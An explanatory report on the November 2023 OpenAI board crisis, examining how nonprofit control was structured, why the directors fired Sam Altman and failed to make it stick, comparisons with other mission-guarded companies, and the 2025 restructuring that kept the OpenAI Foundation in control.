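# What the OpenAI board crisis showed about nonprofit control of frontier AI companies

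## How was the nonprofit supposed to control OpenAI, and what happened when it tried?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. A nonprofit corporation has controlled the business since 2019, when OpenAI first took money from investors. Nonprofit control means that a body with a public mission, rather than the investors, appoints the directors of a for-profit company. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff, executives and investors revolted, and within five days the board agreed to take him back, with most of the directors giving up their seats. Lawyers, former directors and AI safety researchers have argued ever since about what the crisis means for nonprofit control.

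### A charity that needed billions

Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI as a charity in December 2015. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it did, a leading lab should be free to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Backers pledged $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

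By March 2019, OpenAI had changed its plan and expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff (OpenAI, 2019). It wanted to raise that money from investors without giving them control of the organisation, and it knew of no existing legal form that balanced the two aims. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company, a for-profit arm in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. Anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later committed up to $13 billion.

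The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep it all and the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake. The cap mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. Its founders expected success to create orders of magnitude more value than they would owe to investors and staff. They also expected to set lower caps in later funding rounds.

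The cap determined who would get the money. It gave the nonprofit no say in how anyone ran the company.

### The chain of control

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI through a chain of legal entities, described in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024). The nonprofit owned and controlled a small management company, OpenAI GP LLC. That company ran both a partnership in which employees and outside investors held stakes and the partnership's subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority share. A majority of the board could therefore dismiss the chief executive of the whole business.

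Nobody outside the board could dismiss the directors. They were the nonprofit's only legal members, so only they could elect and remove one another, as Fried and Reiter of Harvard Law School explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They call such people "mission guardians", meaning self-appointed individuals who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. This arrangement is very unusual for a startup. Venture capital investors usually take board seats and use them to help hire and fire senior management, according to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025).

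The directors owed their legal duty to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. Fried and Reiter find no duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its charter, the document setting out its principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI also warned investors in writing that they might lose everything. It said it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people generally and not just at particular tasks. Only a minority of the directors could hold financial stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

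A public benefit corporation (PBC), by contrast, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Neither statute nor courts in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, have given directors specific guidance on what to do when these conflict. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a PBC only in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In 2023 the directors had to put the mission first rather than balance it against other interests.

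### The five days

In March 2019 the board had eight members. By November 2023 it had six: Altman; Brockman, who chaired it; Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until a run of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner together held four of the six votes, which was enough to remove him.

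The board told Altman he was fired on a video call at noon on Friday 17 November. Brockman was not on the call. He was removed as chair and quit the company the same day. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision a few minutes before the announcement. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

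Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over the leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that firing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

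At a meeting after the firing, the executives and directors argued about what the mission required. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the board that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". A director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that the director was Toner and recalled that she had put it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

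Toner's answer was defensible under the legal documents. The nonprofit existed to see that AI benefits the public, and investors had agreed in writing that they might lose everything in pursuit of that goal. But her answer sounded very different to people whose jobs and shares were at stake.

On Monday 20 November, more than nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures among 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700. The employees wrote that the directors lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI". Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the firing.

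Late on 21 November, California time, the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Neither returned to the board at that point, though Altman regained his seat in March 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

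### Why the directors acted

Evidence that has come out since the crisis suggests that the board fired Sam Altman mainly because it doubted his honesty, and that its concerns about safety came mainly from those doubts. Because the board explained so little at the time, journalists supplied their own explanation. Much of the reporting that November described a clash between people who wanted to sell products fast and people who feared that AI was becoming dangerous.

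The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between the previous board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the previous board had acted within its discretion but hastily, without a full inquiry or hearing Altman's response, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, since Altman was running the company again by then. But Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review.

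Toner's account agrees with the summary on the main point. In a video deposition played at the trial of Musk's suit, she said the directors had acted because of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Associated Press). In an interview two years earlier, she had given the example that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

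*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists others. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

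Sutskever made the longest case against Altman, in a 52-page memo he wrote at the independent directors' request. It began by alleging that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he set his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year of collecting evidence. In his earlier deposition, however, Sutskever said that he had spent a year considering Altman's removal, and that he gathered screenshots after the directors asked for them.

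The memo had an obvious weakness as evidence, because most or all of its screenshots came from Murati and Sutskever had not checked her stories with the other people involved. When asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He now thinks second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the board's process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. His criticism is close to WilmerHale's, even though he had wanted Altman removed.

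Murati has since confirmed one important charge. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her sworn testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, which he knew about only from Murati when he wrote the memo.

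Several of these complaints concern both honesty and safety. No one has produced evidence that the directors fired Altman because they thought a particular model was too dangerous to release, and to that extent WilmerHale's finding stands. But some of the statements the directors had stopped trusting were about safety checks. Outside directors depend heavily on the chief executive to learn whether a model has passed its review, and they cannot judge the risk without an answer they can trust.

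Two practising lawyers and a governance scholar wrote in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* that a chief executive acts as the board's delegate, and that serious concerns about his candour could by themselves be legal grounds for dismissal. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz go further, arguing that the directors acted responsibly in removing Altman if they could no longer supervise him well enough to tell whether he was serving the charity's purposes. Fried and Reiter, who are more suspicious of the directors' motives, think safety was at least part of the reason but allow that the directors may simply have disliked him.

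In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, and Altman reportedly clashed with her over it. Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point told Altman that he supported removing her from the board. In November, however, he voted with her to remove Altman.

The witnesses also disagree about Murati. She had supplied much of the case against Altman, then worked to bring him back, and she said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, relays Toner's account that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realise that she would decide it. Sutskever told the court that he had backed Altman's return to save the company from destruction.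 His testimony explains why he changed sides but does not retract what he had written.

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. The jury found against Musk in May 2026, but Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a charity, and the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with the board.

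## Why did legal control not hold?

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and they reversed the decision themselves without being overruled by a court or investor. Some scholars attribute the reversal to the board's dependence on money and staff it did not control. Fried and Reiter warn instead that directors who answer to nobody may do too much. Other critics blame how this board handled the firing. Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, concluded that AI companies should not govern themselves at all.

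### What the board did not control

The directors controlled a chain of legal entities and their assets. But OpenAI also depended on researchers who could resign and on computers that belonged to Microsoft. If nearly all the staff leave together for one employer, the board keeps the legal entities and the existing models, but the ability to build new models moves to that employer. OpenAI's board could have stood by its decision, but its new chief executive would have been running a company with almost no staff.

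The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita made this argument within weeks of the crisis in "AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance" (*Harvard Business Review*, 2023). In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Matteo Gatti wrote that Tallarita compared Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and his colleagues to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. OpenAI's rules did not bind people who left the company. Tallarita also doubted that stricter rules would have helped, because a company whose contracts really prevented it from pursuing profit would raise less capital than rivals with vaguer contracts.

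Microsoft had leverage beyond its ability to hire people. It held 49% of the for-profit company's equity, and much of its investment was probably in cloud computing credits. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) concludes that the board yielded to Microsoft's interests even though Microsoft was only a minority investor.

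The order of events only partly supports that conclusion. The directors held out against the investors all weekend and gave way only after the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft's promise of jobs made that threat credible, so Microsoft's influence worked largely through the employees.

The employees also had financial reasons to side with the investors, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) explained. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments under market pressure. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for example by polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Boards that want to stay in charge therefore drop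 the social commitments before any bidder appears.

The usual defence is to take power away from shareholders. OpenAI did that, but it also gave equity to its employees and to Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls them "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can sell their shares if they disagree with the board, OpenAI's engineers could stop the work.

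Employees also had money at risk in November 2023. They had had few chances to sell their shares, and outside investors were preparing to buy some of them. During the crisis, investors were pulling out of these purchases and considering whether to value the equity at zero. The sale closed in February 2024, when the investment firm Thrive Capital bought shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. Leaving aside any dilution, shares worth $1 million at the old price would have sold for about $2.8 million at the new one.

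Nobody can say how much the money influenced employees. In their letter, they complained about the board's competence, and they could have signed either because they sincerely thought Altman should run OpenAI or because they wanted to sell their shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the directors were too far from the company's daily work to sense the mood. This may be true of the outside directors, but it is hard to apply to Sutskever, who was the company's chief scientist.

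Paying people differently might reduce the problem. A company could grant shares whose number depends on its safety record over three years, but someone would have to measure safety, and some dangers might take decades to appear. It could also pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors want such bonds. Startups pay in equity because they have little cash and banks are unwilling to lend to them.

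Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025) argue in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* that companies combining profit with a public purpose, such as OpenAI, inherit the weaknesses of both for-profits and nonprofits. For-profits, they say, grow easily but may let the quality of the knowledge they produce decline, while nonprofits protect their mission but struggle to raise capital. Fried and Reiter quote them as saying that directors appointed to serve the public usually have "largely symbolic" influence. OpenAI's directors had more influence than that, since they could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, but they had no way to keep the company running afterwards.

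### Directors who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that mission guardians may give in to commercial pressure. They think other scholars have neglected a further risk, that guardians may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they believe their mission requires. They call this "double trouble". A company can reward directors for raising profits, but it has no comparable way to reward them for benefiting humanity. If investors cannot replace the guardians either, only the guardians' own judgement restrains them.

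The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to leave the ice cream maker's social mission and brand integrity to an independent board. Nine of the 11 directors chose one another and their successors. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive, and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

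In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The independent directors objected to sales in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Israeli law barred Zinger from refusing customers there while selling in Israel, so ending those sales meant leaving Israel altogether. Unilever's chief executive for the brand added a sentence to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that sentence.

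Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion in market value, according to Fried and Reiter. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott, and Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. Some of the damage is easier to trace, because at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock.

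Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end, sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by making him the owner of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors then sued Unilever and won some concessions, including $5 million for human rights organisations and, later, $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. The directors and Unilever were soon back in court over the payments.

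Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. The new parent company imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge these changes. If the changes stand, the independent directors will have proved easier to remove than they had seemed. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper, possibly this one.

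Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board put the investors' whole stake at risk, Altman stayed, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Sutskever and Murati, whom they count among the most safety-minded researchers, later founded competing companies. Gioino reports that neither founder gave their new company mission guardians. Fried told her that the attempt to make OpenAI safer seemed to have made it less safe.

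The comparison is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster, but within three months the employee share sale valued the company at $80 billion. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if the board had not acted. In their paper, Fried and Reiter write only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". If the directors acted mainly because they could not trust Altman, they certainly lost, but it is less clear that they achieved the opposite of their mission. The paper is also based on three companies, only two of which have had a crisis.

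At both companies, the guardians lost because other people controlled the operations. Unilever ran Ben & Jerry's through a chief executive it had chosen, and could hand over the Israeli business without the board's consent. OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft. "Too much" and "too little" are therefore less opposed than they sound. Fried and Reiter explain why unaccountable directors might start a fight they cannot win, and the directors lose it because they depend on others.

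Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but such directors might not have acted on the complaints about Altman's honesty.

### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Several of the directors' mistakes had little to do with the company's structure. They acted on accusations they had not checked, explained almost nothing in public, and made Murati interim chief executive without securing her support. Excluding Altman and Brockman also left only four directors to plan the dismissal and deal with its consequences.

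The CLS Blue Sky Blog article on the crisis advises boards to reverse a decision if they find that they based it on mistaken impressions or bad information, but warns that a board that reverses itself mainly because of outside pressure will almost always lose credibility. The article also infers that several groups around OpenAI had not fully understood how much authority the nonprofit's board had. If so, the directors had to explain their authority to fire Altman as well as their reasons, and they explained neither well that weekend.

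A better-prepared board could have checked Sutskever's memo, agreed on the succession with Murati, and published the strongest examples on the first day. It could also have waited until the employees had sold their shares. Each step would have removed a reason to join the walkout. But preparation was also risky, because each additional person the directors consulted might have warned Altman and given him time to organise support.

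A board that explained its decision well and chose a popular successor might well have replaced Sam Altman. The employees and investors feared that OpenAI would collapse, but their shares would have kept most of their value under a successor they accepted. The November 2023 crisis did not test whether a board could withhold a very profitable model because it was dangerous. That would be much harder, since the decision itself would cause the financial loss, and neither a good explanation nor a popular successor would prevent it.

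The employee revolt may have made the next board's job harder. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post describes it as "informal unionization without the actual union" and suggests that it could encourage employees elsewhere to defy unpopular board decisions.

### The case for government

Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments must therefore regulate AI companies. Their testimony is valuable because few people have had as much formal power over a leading AI company. But they also had an interest in this argument, since it puts less of the blame on how they handled the firing.

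Tallarita reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Corporate governance deals with surprises by giving someone the right to decide how to respond. That right is of little use if the company can't control an AI system or switch it off. According to Gatti's review for Jotwell, Tallarita thinks good governance can help for a while, and recommends that AI companies appoint directors with more varied viewpoints. But he ultimately wants legal controls like those governments use against nuclear proliferation.

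Competition is another reason to involve the state. Fried and Reiter point out that if one company's guardians give up a profitable but dangerous project, companies without guardians will rush to take it up. Even a board that won every internal fight would therefore do little for public safety.

In *Is It Really About Purpose?*, Eldar and Ørberg (2025) blame a more specific gap in American law. The law heavily restricts private foundations, which usually depend on one donor or a small group. One exception lets such a foundation own a business if the business distributes all its income and has no outside investors. OpenAI was a public charity, and public charities face few such limits. Lawmakers had worried about charities' donors, but the pressure at OpenAI came from people with a stake in the business.

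Eldar and Ørberg want the law to keep a nonprofit's board independent of anyone with a financial interest in the company it controls. This would have done little to help OpenAI's board in 2023. Its directors apparently held little or no equity, according to Fried and Reiter, but they still lost control of the company. Eldar and Ørberg also call for strong public supervision, which might have helped more.

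The crisis is better evidence against self-governance than for any particular kind of regulation. State attorneys general already supervise charities, but Tallarita has argued elsewhere that they are too busy and understaffed to do it adequately.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Nonprofits have controlled some large companies for decades without driving away outside investors. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes in the American chocolate maker Hershey, so it can choose the whole board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. According to Eldar and Ørberg, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found in 2021 that foundation-owned companies in Denmark performed strongly, although standard theory predicts that such companies will do badly because nobody in charge profits personally from good management.

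Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a nonprofit to control a company, which resolves much of the apparent conflict with OpenAI's experience. A nonprofit owns an "income-generating for-profit" to raise money for charitable work that it does or funds elsewhere. It controls a "socially oriented for-profit" so that the business itself will pursue a social aim, especially one that ordinary owners would probably abandon.

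Hershey and Novo Nordisk generate income for the nonprofits that control them. The Hershey Trust uses its share of the profits to fund a school for children in need. Fried and Reiter note that three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four purposes, such as supporting medical research, require a steady flow of cash from the company. These nonprofits may disagree with other shareholders about how much profit to pay out and how much to reinvest, but they all want the company to make money. By contrast, OpenAI in 2023 was a socially oriented company, and its directors' duty might have required them to give up profits. Hershey and Novo Nordisk show that nonprofit control can last, but they are poor evidence that it can make a company act against its investors' interests.

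Even making business-owning foundations pay out money required legislation in Denmark. A government survey found that 64.4% of these foundations paid out nothing in 1982. Denmark passed a law in 1984, and its regulator now makes foundations distribute a reasonable amount. Eldar and Ørberg consider the problem largely solved. The Danish case supports Toner and McCauley's view that private bodies need public supervision, but a regulator can check a charity's payments far more easily than it can judge whether an AI company is being careful enough.

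The closer comparisons are smaller or have no outside investors. A trust controls the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, which pursues environmental aims, and a foundation holds all the votes in DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies the safety of ships and energy projects. Better Society Capital, which invests in British charities and social businesses, is closer to OpenAI's old arrangement. Its majority owner is a trust that protects its mission, and four large banks also hold shares. Shareholders can receive no more than half of its accumulated profits after tax.

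Fried and Reiter do not include it among their three companies, perhaps because its mission conflicts less sharply with its investors' interests. It also does not have to compete for the researchers and computing power needed to build the most advanced AI.

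## How did the crisis affect OpenAI's restructuring, and does the nonprofit still control the company?

Thirteen months after the crisis, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended nonprofit control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, and in October it settled with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. It gave up its claim to all profits above the cap in exchange for 26% of the company.

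### From the December 2024 plan to the settlement

OpenAI (2024) published a plan that December to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares that did not give it control, and it would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

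OpenAI said it was restructuring to raise more money, because investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It had just raised $6.6 billion, the largest venture capital round in history according to Fortune (2024). Fried and Reiter add that the Japanese investment group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped-profit company with an uncapped one.

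Former staff objected within a day. Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI, worried that a rich nonprofit alongside the PBC would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain, a separate campaign whose organisers include the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, wrote to both attorneys general that month. In *An Open Letter*, the campaign asked why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

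OpenAI could not easily ignore the two officials. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, started her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan, and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI said its board made the decision after talking to civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general.

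Not For Private Gain objected that the PBC's directors would still not have to put the mission above investors' interests, which the old company's operating agreement had required. The October settlement imposed that requirement for decisions about safety and security, but not for other decisions.

### What the crisis had to do with it

Both sides cited the crisis in their arguments to Bonta. The April petitioners claimed that employees had backed Altman in November 2023 to protect their financial stakes. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) called this an "outrageous claim" that had no support, and said the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever" from the crisis. Within months of the crisis, the board had added five independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a Mission & Strategy Committee. These were real improvements,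 but the new directors had their seats because the old board had been defeated.

Soon after the crisis, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that a new board might dissolve the charity or rewrite its purposes to suit investors. The charity would normally have to notify regulators of either step, and they urged regulators to stay alert despite depleted budgets. The December 2024 plan came close to what they had feared, and the regulators did step in. Not For Private Gain's question about Altman relied on his testimony from May 2023, six months before the board fired him.

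It is harder to show that the crisis caused the restructuring. OpenAI's announcement included a history of its structure that went from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 to new reasoning models in 2024 without mentioning Altman's firing. Investors' known complaints were about the profit cap and the unfamiliar form of equity. But OpenAI did complain that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", and investors had seen what that could mean when the board fired Altman in November 2023. Fried and Reiter infer that OpenAI hoped to reduce the directors' power. They may be right, but OpenAI needed capital and would probably have sought to offer ordinary shares even if the board had never fired Altman.

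The nonprofit kept control mainly because the founders had set OpenAI up as a charity in 2015, which gave the attorneys general their authority. Jennings did not mention the crisis when she announced the settlement. Fried told Gioino that nobody had ever judged OpenAI's arrangement the best possible, only the best available given how OpenAI began.

### What the Foundation can do

The conditions appear in Jennings's announcement and, in more detail, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. It holds this power through a special class of shares, which only it can decide to give up.

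The Foundation can also remove the PBC's directors. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, if they have two thirds of the votes that the Foundation does not hold. Fried and Reiter expect this right to have little effect, since the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. In October 2025 Microsoft owned 27% of the company, while other investors and staff owned 47%. If each share carries one vote, those investors and staff could not have reached two thirds without Microsoft.

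The Foundation can veto a change to the PBC's mission, a merger, a sale of major assets, and most new classes of shares that can vote on directors. It must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, or to losing its right to appoint directors. The memorandum does not give Bonta a veto, but the notice gives him time to go to court.

Directors of a PBC normally balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but on safety and security issues the company's certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They therefore cannot lawfully release a dangerous model because it would be very profitable. Shareholders cannot hold directors liable for following this rule.

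The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the PBC's. It can demand safety measures or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive, including safety information. Kolter therefore depends less on the chief executive for information than the outside directors did in 2023, although the company's staff still produce it.

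The committee existed before the restructuring, and a September 2024 board resolution defines its powers. OpenAI had not published that resolution by November 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The campaign called the settlement a substantial improvement on the original plan. It particularly regretted that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover other conflicts between profit and the public, such as lobbying, and that the nonprofit lost its special right to govern AGI. OpenAI had previously excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence.

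### Who could take the directors to court

An investor who sued the PBC's directors for sacrificing too much profit would have little chance of winning. Suppose the board spent $1 billion on free access for schools. Under Delaware law, its decision would stand if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and made a choice that at least some people of sound judgement would approve. Fried and Reiter call this a very low bar. Even directors who failed the test would not have to pay damages unless they had a conflict of interest. While the company remains unlisted, only shareholders who own at least 2% of it can bring such a case. At the valuation of about $500 billion implied by the October 2025 terms, a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion.

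The same test, which is lenient to boards, would apply if a shareholder who cared about the mission sued a board for favouring profit. Members of the public cannot sue over how the board balances profit and mission, because a PBC's directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit.

That leaves the attorneys general, who can act against the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission. They could in principle intervene if the Foundation kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California's memorandum also entitles Bonta's office to meet senior PBC staff every quarter and members of the Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. Not For Private Gain says this may lead to more active supervision than before, even though the nonprofit now has less direct control over the business.

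### What the nonprofit gave up

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the company's equity, as well as its claim to everything above the cap. Its new 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. It also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. At the time, OpenAI didn't disclose the size of the warrant or the details of the caps it was removing, so outsiders couldn't compare the nonprofit's old and new holdings exactly.

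A simplified example shows when each is worth more. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion. The example leaves out the warrant, the timing of payments and any new shares.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's old claim | Nonprofit's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
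| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit receives more under the new terms than the old ones until the total reaches about 1.35 times what the caps would have allowed everyone else. Above that, it receives less, and the gap soon becomes very large. A total of $5 trillion is ten times the company's value in October 2025, so the warrant would probably apply, but it would have to raise the Foundation's share from 26% to 80% to match the old terms.

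The Foundation thus gave up most of its claim to the vast wealth the founders had in mind when they set the caps. In return, it got a large stake that is valuable even if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant's 15-year deadline will make the Foundation favour speed when the public needs caution. The old claim also paid well only if OpenAI grew enormously, but it had no deadline.

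### Is it still control?

Fried and Reiter think the directors are about as free to override investors as they were in 2023, because investors still cannot replace them and the new duties to shareholders are too weak to restrain them. But Fried and Reiter doubt the present directors will provoke another crisis soon, because the directors know that engineers can leave, rivals have caught up, and the Foundation's charitable budget grows with the company's value. They think the directors may instead be tempted to put profit first.

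In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), Eldar and Ørberg argue that OpenAI has changed from a company that a nonprofit controls to serve its mission into one that mainly earns income for a charity, much like Novo Nordisk. They cite as evidence the end of the profit cap and the Foundation's $25 billion commitment to health, disease research and AI resilience. Under that model, a defence contract can count as a way to fund the charity's work.

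These views conflict less than they seem to, since Fried and Reiter describe what the directors are allowed to do and Eldar and Ørberg describe what the directors have reason to do. But Eldar and Ørberg leave out the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases. Neither has an obvious equivalent at a chocolate maker or a drug company, and both could require OpenAI to give up income. Their description therefore fits OpenAI's ordinary business better than its decisions about dangerous models.

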